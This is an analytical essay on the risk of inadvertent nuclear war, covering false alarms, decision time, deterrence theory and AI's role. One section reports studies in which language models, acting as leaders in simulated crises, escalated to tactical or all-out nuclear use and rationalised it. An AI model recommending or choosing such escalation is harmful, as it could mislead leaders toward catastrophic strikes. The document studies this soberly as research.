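A government may worry more about what a rival far ahead in AI might invent than about any particular satellite. Geist and Lohn set aside superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at almost everything, because they thought it would make the world unrecognisable and there was little agreement about whether it was coming.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it might dominate them if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. They expected rivals to sabotage such a project before it got that far, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with physical attacks on data centres. They thought each state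 would foresee this, so none would make an all-out attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

Sabotage of this kind would be preventive and motivated by desperation. A government could feel desperate even if it didn't believe in superintelligence, for example because it expected a rival's AI to speed up research on finding submarines.

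The timing of such a loss is very hard to estimate. If a government thinks its rival has a 20 per cent chance each year of gaining a decisive lead, the chance over three years is 49 per cent, and waiting looks reckless. If the annual chance is really 2 per cent, it rises to only 6 per cent over three years, and attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres looks much more reckless. Warning satellites cannot help with this estimate, and rival laboratories have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide their progress.

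Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied in March 2025 that the comparison with mutual assured destruction was weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme depends on a willingness to attack first. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that the scheme would need clearer limits, set early enough that rivals could see when someone was about to cross them.

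The threat of sabotage is also harder to act on than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state would know if it had been attacked with nuclear weapons but may not be able to tell when a rival has reached some level of AI. It would have to rely on intelligence reports and guesses, and the rival could spread its work across many sites or copy a finished model elsewhere. The best argument for the scheme is that cyber sabotage that merely delayed a project would be much less destructive than a strike on missile silos, and might give both governments time to negotiate. But that depends on the victim not responding with something worse.

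Fetter and Sankaran think it unlikely that any technologically advanced state could gain a lasting ability to protect itself from a rival's nuclear forces, because a state that is behind in one field will look for an offsetting advantage in another. A state that can build decoys, more missiles or quieter submarines has less to fear from waiting. This argument would be weaker if AI sped up its own development so much that the leader's advantage kept growing. Nobody can yet say how large a lead would overcome a nuclear deterrent.

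Governments that expected this kind of sabotage would also have a new source of false alarms. Data centres catch fire, cooling systems fail and training runs go wrong for ordinary reasons. A government that had spent years expecting a rival to attack its AI project might mistake such a failure for an attack. If its armed forces used the same data centre, it might also wonder whether the rival would attack its missiles next.

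## Whether an alarmed leader would strike

A government that mistook a data centre fire for sabotage would still be far from launching nuclear weapons. Such an alarm would lead to nuclear use only if four things were true.

1. Sensors, computers or people produce false or ambiguous signs of an attack.
2. At least one of these signs reaches a leader before anyone has refuted it.
3. The leader has too little time to check it.
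4. The leader decides that striking is better than waiting.

A launch needs all four steps, so the yearly risk is roughly the number of false signs per year multiplied by the chance of each later step. The figures below are invented and only show how the steps combine.

| | Calm year | Year of continuous crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false signs | 3 | 6 |
| Chance that one reaches the leader unrefuted | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
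| Chance that the leader cannot check it in time | 1 in 2 | 4 in 5 |
| Chance that the leader then strikes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Average gap between mistaken launches | 6,700 years | 42 years |

Although the crisis makes no single step more than ten times worse, the changes together multiply the risk by 160. Real crises are shorter than a year, but two weeks of crisis in an otherwise calm year would still carry about six times as much risk as the other fifty weeks.

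### Alarms that reach the top

Few dispute that false signs of attack occur. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's paper for RAND, lists training exercises, weather and malfunctions among the events that the United States or Russia could misread, and all three have caused false alarms.

Few false alarms reach a leader. Every known false alarm ended without a launch, usually because officers worked out what was wrong. One alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski and came within a minute of reaching President Carter, and analysts still argue about whether the alarm over the 1995 Norwegian rocket reached Boris Yeltsin in time for him to decide anything. The record is therefore fairly good evidence of how warning officers respond to false alarms, but it offers almost no evidence of how a president would respond.

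Leaders' past restraint during false alarms is weak evidence that future leaders would hold back. If 20 leaders had each faced a false alarm that had not yet been refuted, and all 20 had held back, that would give 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 14 per cent of leaders would strike in that situation. If only two leaders had faced one, that upper limit would be 78 per cent.

The historical record may also make the risk look lower than it was. If the Cold War had happened 100 times, with ten dangerous alarms each time and a 5 per cent chance of each alarm starting a war, about 60 of those Cold Wars would have ended without one. Historians in those 60 would find the same spotless record as if the risk had been zero. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) raises this survivorship problem about the apparent strength of the taboo against using nuclear weapons. A clean record is still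 some evidence that the risk was low, because many people would probably have survived in the other 40 cases and would be studying a record that included a war.

A bigger problem is that most of the known alarms came when the two sides were not in a direct confrontation. In a crisis, as the earlier calculation showed, officers have better reason to believe the same warning. The officers who quickly dismissed past alarms might not have done so in a crisis, and perhaps should not have.

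### How much time there is

American officers and the president would share about 13 minutes to assess an attack from Russian territory and decide what to do. During a false alarm in November 1979, it took about six minutes to find that the satellites showed no attack. A check of that length would fit within 13 minutes, but it would take up most of the roughly eight minutes available if a nearby submarine attacked.

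During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, President Kennedy's advisers had 13 days. According to Payne, the recordings of their meetings last 43 hours, about 200 times as long as those 13 minutes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that many of the most dangerous ideas came up in the first days and that Kennedy's team later dropped them. People under stress tend to fix on the first plan anyone suggests, and 13 minutes may be too short to consider another.

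The same article argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around sensors and defences, will cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. That is probably too strong for the United States. An ordinary rocket carries a glide weapon into space or near it, and infrared satellites can see the rocket burn. Radar confirmation comes later than it would for a ballistic missile, because the glide weapon flies lower and stays below the radar's horizon for longer. A president might therefore have as long to decide but spend more of that time relying on only one kind of sensor. A state without good satellites would also have less time to decide.

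More information does not necessarily help an alarmed leader. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) warns that AI can produce warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. Suppose a leader has ten minutes to read 20 reports that take a minute each. If only one refutes the alarm and they are in random order, the leader has a 50 per cent chance of missing it. AI could sort the reports, but the leader would then depend on it to sort them correctly.

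Slovic and Lin add that accurate reports can also cause alarm. In their imaginary exercise, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. A worried official, unsure what this means, thinks the other side may be preparing for something worse.

These deadlines assume that the leader wants to launch before the missiles land, which a president with secure submarines does not need to do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that the option of a rapid launch adds no appreciable security and that missiles should be taken off high alert. Governments therefore partly choose this time pressure in peacetime, though a state that could lose its whole arsenal in half an hour has much less choice.

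### Whether striking would look better than waiting

History gives some support to the view that leaders hold back. The political scientist Dan Reiter examined the interstate wars since 1816 in a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, and found only three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. He argued that the political drawbacks of attacking first restrain leaders even when they are afraid.

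On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders had good intelligence that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, as they did. The prime minister, Golda Meir, still turned down a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor.

Reiter counted three wars that began this way, but how often alarmed leaders strike also depends on how many times a leader has expected an imminent attack, and nobody has a reliable count of those occasions. Three wars would mean that leaders struck 3 per cent of the time if there have been 100 such occasions, or 30 per cent if there have been ten.

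A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state would probably bring about the destruction the leader feared, which is a far stronger reason to wait than Meir had. But a president who launched on warning would believe the other side had already fired. The launch would feel like retaliation, so the president would mostly stop worrying about looking like the aggressor.

Fear of an incoming attack is only one motive for using nuclear weapons. Bunn's lecture slides, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), list several others, including saving a regime, forcing a rival to give way and using weapons before an enemy destroys them. Bunn notes that in 2022 American agencies put the chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukraine never got that far, so nobody knows whether the agencies were right. Their estimate concerned desperation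 over losing territory and did not involve any warning of a nuclear attack on Russia.

Slovic and Lin worry mainly that leaders may not grasp what a strike would do. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States could win by fighting on, but a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to fighting on, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill two million. Slovic calls this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not keep up with the number of deaths.

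In the threshold model, *C* is the harm from striking in error. Numbing makes *C* feel smaller than it is, so a leader would need less evidence of an attack before striking looked worthwhile.

The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing two million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent, mostly because killing 100,000 now looked moderate. Whoever draws up a president's list of options can therefore make one more attractive by putting a worse one next to it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports the experiments, also found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American deaths rose.

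None of these participants was a leader. They had no warning of an attack to assess and no deadline, and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Although the experiments are good evidence that ordinary people weigh mass death badly, they only weakly support the claim that a president would fire at Russia on a doubtful warning.

The last of the four steps, that an alarmed leader would strike, has the least support, at least for a government with secure submarines in peacetime. Such a government would risk a great deal by striking in error and very little by waiting. The argument is much stronger for a government in a serious crisis that expects to lose its only missiles, but there are no past cases to learn from.

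### An estimate for the United States and Russia

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to quantify the whole chain from false alarm to launch for the United States and Russia. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to find which combinations of smaller failures would produce a large one. A launch in response to a false alarm sits at the top, with the things that would have to go wrong below it. They treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms arrive at random but at a steady average rate.

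In their main case, the yearly chance of such a war was roughly 1 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from about 0.02 to 7 per cent, a spread of some 350 times. The next table extends these rates over time.

| Yearly chance | Chance of at least one war in 50 years | Chance of no war from 1975 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 68% |
| 7% | 97% | 6% |

The last column compares the estimate with what happened. A risk of 7 per cent a year looks too high, because 38 peaceful years would then have been very lucky. The record is not enough to distinguish 0.02 per cent from 1 per cent, although the danger would be remote at the lower rate and a person born today would have a fair chance of seeing a strike at the higher one.

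A better model would not narrow the range of estimates much, because analysts have to guess how often a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, and the result depends directly on that guess. They can look up how often radars and satellites gave false alarms, at least for some years. Bunn points out that even a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three researchers worked, Barrett and colleagues found that the risk fell if each country kept its missile submarines farther from the other's coast, giving the other side more time to decide. It also fell if both countries lowered their alert levels part of the time. They did not recommend either step outright, because they had not studied whether it might make a deliberate attack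 more likely.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Since 2024, several research groups have put language models through false alarms, a test they can repeat as often as they like but could not run on large numbers of presidents. The results are much better evidence of the advice a leader might get from a model than of what the leader would do.

In one of the earliest studies, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries, each run by a copy of the same language model. Most of the models they tested escalated, and some entered arms races that occasionally ended in nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models Rivera's team tested are now several generations old.

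Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate study in February 2026. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. They picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models knew the game would end after 12 to 20 turns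 and that whoever was ahead then would win.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The first three rows count each model's 14 appearances, and the last two exclude games a model played against itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, the figure newspapers reported. Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a move at the nuclear level, which could be as mild as an announcement. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game.

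GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game to the other models when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one of these games, its reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". This closely resembles desperation, because the model expected a loss it could not reverse and could no longer wait.

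One scenario comes very close to alarm without adversary action. Payne told the players that intelligence showed the opponent preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours, and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Both players apparently got the same briefing, so each was warned of an attack that the other had not decided on. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini treated the briefing as true and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. In a game against Gemini, Claude noticed that its intelligence had significant gaps and began by pulling its forces back. Gemini then de-escalated too.

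Gemini's attack doesn't show how often alarm leads to war, because the experimenter supplied three of the four steps. The models were told that the attack against them was real, that time was short and that striking first would probably save them. Claude's response is more interesting, since it shows that a player could question the evidence even after that briefing.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the player who chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The number of deaths did not affect who won. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to use nuclear weapons and very little reason to concede anything, which may explain some of the results that surprised Payne.

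Accidents pushed in the same direction. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme, and only that model knew about the change. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate. Models reached all-out war three times, and two of those were accidents that replaced less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Payne reports this openly, and real accidents in a nuclear crisis probably do make things worse more often than better. Still, in 21 games, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

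Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI got very different results with a simpler method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose from a short list of answers. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and actual use less than 2 per cent of the time.

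The gap between the two studies arises partly because a game gives a model repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in 26 per cent of 15-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, which has an opponent who escalates, a score and sometimes a deadline. Testing different models does not explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

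The inconsistency may matter more than the averages to a leader who might one day get advice from such a model. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others, which an officer who asked only once could not know. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8 percentage points for one model and by 4 for two others.

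Jensen and colleagues report in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some language models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The nine models tested each played an invented country with a nuclear monopoly in a contest over a resource called "oranium". The history of the game was always the same, and the model made a single decision in the tenth round.

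Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people, and the human war games on hacking nuclear command systems used a different crisis and different rules, so their results can't be fairly compared with those from models. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues directly compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. If that holds for nuclear crises, Payne's results overstate how aggressively leaders would act, but they would still be a good reason not to ask a model what to do.

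Nobody has measured well how people decide after an AI model has shaped the information they receive. The European Leadership Network (2026) made a start with a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with AI-assisted reports. The workshop produced reflections on bias and group behaviour, but did not measure how often participants chose a given action.

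### Threats that a machine would carry out

AI Frontiers argues that the simulations have little relevance because no leader would let an AI make the decision. On its account, politicians would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court judge, let alone decide whether to start a nuclear war. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive about peacetime and about letting an AI decide freely.

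A leader might still want to give up some control to make a nuclear threat more believable. Threats to start a nuclear war are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, but the other side has to take a threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. All of them read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO not to intervene. The warning was a vague threat for some participants, an explicit nuclear threat for others, and an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system for the rest.

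Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones, and people were more willing to give in to them. Automation added to this effect in all three samples, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence somewhat inconsistent. Automation also had drawbacks for the country making the threat, since the public became more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than after a vague threat. Members of the public, but not members of parliament, thought an automated system more likely to cause an accidental launch. This is a little worrying because members of parliament would be the ones advising a prime minister.

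The researchers do not want anyone to build such a system. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, which they published in August 2026, returns to the subject and warns that a government might build one for bargaining and still have it in place during a false alarm. The leader would have decided to strike long before the alarm, so nobody would be left to question whether the alarm was real.

The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is the closest thing to an automatic launch system that has existed, though it was less automatic than its reputation. It used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to detect signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. A false report from a satellite could not have set it off, because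 the system required signs of actual explosions. Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less desperate to launch on a warning, since they could expect retaliation to happen without them. A system that acted on missile warnings would have the opposite effect.

### What promises of human control cover

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and does not legally bind either government.

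Other governments have made similar promises. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control. Messmer suggests that states unwilling to sign a joint statement could make their own declarations. AI Frontiers gives the agreement between Biden and Xi less weight, arguing that it was easy to reach because neither leader would ever have considered anything else.

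The promises are worth having because they rule out a machine that launches by itself. They might not rule out Perimeter, since an officer made the last decision. They ensure that a person takes the last of the four steps, but they don't cover the other three, including how a warning is produced, who wrote the intelligence report and what software drew up the list of options.

How much protection that person gives depends on what he or she can find out independently. In June 1980, officers had direct satellite feeds that contradicted their screens. In 1967, they had solar forecasts. Stanislav Petrov knew his computer's faults and thought that five missiles made no sense as an attack. All of them had information that did not come from the faulty equipment. If a single program read the sensors, wrote the briefing and ranked the options, and it was wrong, the president would see a warning, an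 explanation and a recommendation that all agreed. He or she would have only a few minutes to decide and only a hunch as a reason to reject them.

Such a president would fully control the decision, and the government would have kept its promise. A more useful commitment would also cover the information the president receives, for example by requiring a second report from people who use different sensors and software and can reach the president directly. A government could do this without a rival's agreement, because its own leader would benefit most.

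## What Cold War deterrence theory assumed, and what changes

Giving a president a second source of information is an unusual remedy in a field built around threats, because it threatens nobody. American strategists developed most of deterrence theory in the 1950s and 1960s, relying on five assumptions about where danger comes from and what governments can know. Some of the sharpest objections came from within that same small group, though later critics sometimes write as if nobody at the time had questioned the assumptions.

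### Danger comes from a rival's choice

Early writers such as Bernard Brodie, William Kaufmann and Thomas Schelling treated deterrence as a way of influencing another government's decision. If the government expects to lose more from an attack than it could gain, it will not attack.

Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen can start a war only if a leader decides to respond to it, so threats can help prevent accidental war too. But deterrence is harder during a false alarm, because the threat has to make starting a war look worse than waiting for one that seems to be coming anyway, rather than just worse than peace.

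Part of the assumption still holds. Nobody can deter a faulty chip, but a rival can influence the leader who receives its false report. This is difficult because the leader is already frightened, and Schelling saw that much of what makes attacking look dangerous also makes waiting look dangerous.

The political scientist Robert Jervis used the security dilemma to explain how governments can become frightened even when nobody means any harm. Before 1914, Russia planned to enlarge its standing army by 40 per cent and built railways to carry troops west. Russian leaders wanted protection from Germany, but German generals saw a growing threat. Satellites that watch a rival's roads are similarly ambiguous, because they could help their owner detect preparations for an attack or destroy missile launchers. Johnson adds that the dilemma is worse when attacking is relatively easy.

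In the 1980s Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein questioned the usual account of why states attack. They called deterrence a theory of opportunity, in which a hostile government looks for a weak point and attacks when it finds one. In many of the cases they studied, desperate leaders had attacked out of need, because they thought doing nothing would be worse. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that the United States was much stronger. The United States imposed an oil embargo to restrain them, but they concluded that waiting would weaken their position and attacked Pearl Harbor. In 1973 Egypt's leaders expected heavy losses against a stronger Israel but attacked anyway.

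Lebow and Stein relied on ten cases in which deterrence had failed, so their evidence cannot show how often threats work. They replied that successes are hard to identify because a successful threat may leave no evidence. Also, neither Japan nor Egypt faced an openly declared nuclear threat. But the cases show that a government can understand a threat and still attack.

Scott Sagan studied how the armed forces' own safeguards can fail. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) retells an episode from his book *The Limits of Safety*. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling to crews that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors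 took off.

AI and cyber operations add to this old problem. Threats would not stop a chatbot from misidentifying a ship's cargo, just as they would not have stopped the bear. More systems can now go wrong, and some of them explain their errors in fluent prose, but the basic problem is the same. That would change if AI systems began to deceive governments on their own initiative, which is still hypothetical.

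### Signals have an identifiable author

A threat works only if the rival knows who is making it and roughly what it means. Cold War strategists wrote at length about making threats believable, but mostly assumed the rival would know who had made them. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Sensors can usually show where a missile came from, although one fired from a submarine in mid-ocean is harder to attribute.

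Some strategists worried about misattributed attacks in their work on catalytic war, but Schelling complained that novelists had described the route to accidental war more explicitly than analysts had. One example was Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, though Schelling thought its plot a little too easy. In the novel, Albania bombs Naples and an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv. Egypt then bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against the Soviet Union.

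A third party no longer needs a bomb to mislead a government. Johnson describes how, during a crisis, it could spread false reports that a nuclear weapon had exploded or that missiles had left their bases. In 2018 people in Hawaii received a mistaken phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Johnson suggests that North Korea could cause similar confusion on purpose, by issuing false alerts and undermining real ones.

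After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2019, false stories and doctored pictures spread on social media during a heated election campaign and encouraged calls for retaliation against Pakistan. Their effect is hard to judge, because many Indians would have demanded retaliation for the attack itself.

Sabotage is another signal whose source may be unclear. Johnson mentions allegations that the United States has used cyber operations to undermine Iranian and North Korean confidence in their own forces. Engineers who suspect sabotage cannot easily attribute a failed test to an ordinary fault such as a bad weld. Even if sabotage caused only one of ten missile failures, they may suspect it in all ten.

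New technology has weakened this assumption more than the other four. In 1960, alarming a nuclear-armed state usually required an aircraft, a missile or a bomb, which few organisations had. Now a small group could do it by forging a video or breaking into a network. This is almost a change in kind, though small groups' ability to launch an actual missile attack has changed much less.

### Nuclear warning is separate from conventional war

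Brodie observed in 1965 that people drew a sharp distinction between nuclear weapons and all others, and he thought the distinction was growing stronger. Herman Kahn imagined escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, with thresholds that a government would notice before it crossed them. If both sides recognise the same thresholds, a conventional war should not look like the start of a nuclear one.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Wohlstetter wrote that "a limited war involving the major powers is explosive" and that a sudden defeat could make waiting seem more dangerous. Posen's later work on NATO's naval plans raised a similar worry.

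According to Trinkunas and Lin, strategists used to generally believe that only nuclear weapons could destroy nuclear forces. This helped stability because an attacker could expect a nuclear response. An attacker that used malware and precise conventional missiles might expect the victim to hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. The victim could foresee this and become alarmed earlier in a conventional war.

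Rivals may also disagree about where the new weapons belong on Kahn's ladder. Johnson points out that one government may consider a cyberattack a minor step while its rival thinks the attack has crossed a major threshold. Rivals could disagree about the original ladder too, but by 1965 both superpowers had spent twenty years thinking about nuclear explosions, and today they have much less shared experience of hacking each other's command systems.

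The war in Ukraine, however, shows that advanced conventional weapons do not automatically cause nuclear escalation. It has involved cyberattacks, hypersonic missiles, drones and long-range strikes, and Trinkunas and Lin note that their use has not led to nuclear escalation. They suggest that such weapons may even let governments achieve their aims without nuclear use. But American officials seriously feared Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. The United States and Russia have also not fought each other directly, so the war does not show what happens when two nuclear-armed states attack each other's warning systems.

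Nuclear and conventional forces were already mixed together in the 1980s, but they now share more equipment that a rival has an ordinary military reason to attack.

### Each side can judge whether its forces would survive

In the 1950s, many people believed that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other more or less automatically. Wohlstetter named Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger and George Kennan among them, and cited the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle. The journalist Richard Rovere argued that even if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that even if each bomber had an extremely strong shelter at a separate base, its chance of surviving such an attack would be about one in a million.

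Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force that has to strike second:

1. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime.
2. It must survive the attack.
3. Its leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must have enough fuel to reach enemy territory.
5. It must get past the enemy's defences.
6. It must destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation.

Small losses at each hurdle compound. Suppose a state has 100 weapons, and each has an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles. About 33 would destroy their targets. If a rival's sensors and AI cut the chance of surviving the attack to 40 per cent, the number falls to 16. If malware also cuts the chance of receiving the order to 40 per cent, it falls to eight. These figures are averages, and a broken command network could stop every weapon at once.

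A government cannot know most of these percentages, and experts have got them badly wrong. In 1956 Patrick Blackett, a Nobel-winning physicist, thought the United States had probably not found a way to make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later Wohlstetter described such warheads as common knowledge. They invalidated Blackett's calculations, which had made the balance look stable.

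The Cuban missile crisis shows how a new sensor can change a government's view of its own forces. In the summer of 1961 American satellites began to reveal how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. That October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced American superiority in a speech that the Kennedy administration hoped would restrain Moscow. Soviet leaders already knew they were behind, but they now learned that Washington knew it too and could probably locate their missiles. Lebow argues that this helped push Nikita Khrushchev into sending missiles to Cuba.

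At a meeting in Massachusetts in 1987, three Soviet officials said the nuclear imbalance and the defense of Cuba had both motivated Khrushchev, but they disagreed about which mattered more. One said Khrushchev himself had not expected an American first strike, though many Soviet officials had. None of them mentioned Gilpatric's speech, so the evidence that the Soviets feared American superiority is stronger than the evidence that the speech caused this fear. Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, two of Kennedy's closest advisers, were surprised that anyone in Moscow could have feared a first strike, because they knew they had never intended one.

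Survivability is harder to judge today because more of it depends on a rival's software, which satellites cannot detect. Small arsenals leave less room for error. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) doubt that China and North Korea believe their forces would survive an American attack, and say Washington has encouraged this fear by refusing to accept that it is vulnerable to either country. They also summarise a study by Christopher Clary, which found that newer nuclear states' forces would probably survive but their governments would still become more afraid.

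This too is a change of degree, because Wohlstetter already considered survivability hard to achieve and easy to lose. A government that worries about a rival's sensors is worried about losing it.

### There are two main players

Most Cold War theory concerned two superpowers. Six states had nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but four of them had much smaller arsenals and usually leaned towards Washington or Moscow. Caitlin Talmadge argues in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book that the United States, Russia and China now compete with one another, and that their rivalries can affect regional ones, such as those between India, Pakistan and China.

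Two states form one pair, three states form three, and nine states form 36. Most of these pairs are not rivals, so danger grows less than the number of pairs. But a third rival creates a problem that two rivals do not have. Suppose A, B and C are rivals, and A and B each want at least as many warheads as their two rivals combined. A then needs at least B + C, and B needs at least A + C. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2C, which is impossible if C has any warheads. Three states that measure safety this way can never all feel safe, but they could if each judged its safety only by whether enough of its own forces would survive an attack.

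Wohlstetter took other nuclear states seriously but doubted that all of them could deter an attack. Small arsenals close to the Soviet Union would be easy to destroy, so acquiring nuclear weapons might bring prestige without safety. New nuclear states still face much the same problem. Narang and Sagan also describe research by Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver, who expect many such states to keep tight control of their weapons in peacetime and hand launch authority to commanders during a crisis, which is the worst time to do it.

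Talmadge thinks a world with more nuclear rivals might deter deliberate attacks slightly better, because nobody could predict who else would join a war. But the same uncertainty gives governments more ways to get into a war by accident. Talmadge adapts an old argument about the spread of nuclear weapons to conclude that "more may be somewhat better, until it is much worse." This forecast is based on reasoning and historical examples, and nobody has measured either effect.

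The move from two main players to several is a qualitative change, but politics caused most of it. China would be a third major nuclear power even without machine learning. Technology adds players that lack nuclear weapons, because many more states and groups can now obtain hacking tools and drones.

### How large the break is

Trinkunas and Lin make the strongest case for a break with the past, arguing that the old assumptions of rationality and deterrence no longer hold because of emerging technologies. They emphasise new threats to nuclear forces, the spread of technology to more states, and psychology. People under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts, and the resulting errors follow patterns instead of cancelling out. New technology can make this worse by giving leaders more information and less time.

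The psychology is a good reason to doubt deterrence theory, but most of it is not new. Leaders used the same mental shortcuts in 1962, and Lebow and Stein criticised the assumption of rational choice in the 1980s. If leaders do not calculate as the theory expects, the theory was wrong long before anyone proposed using AI in command centres.

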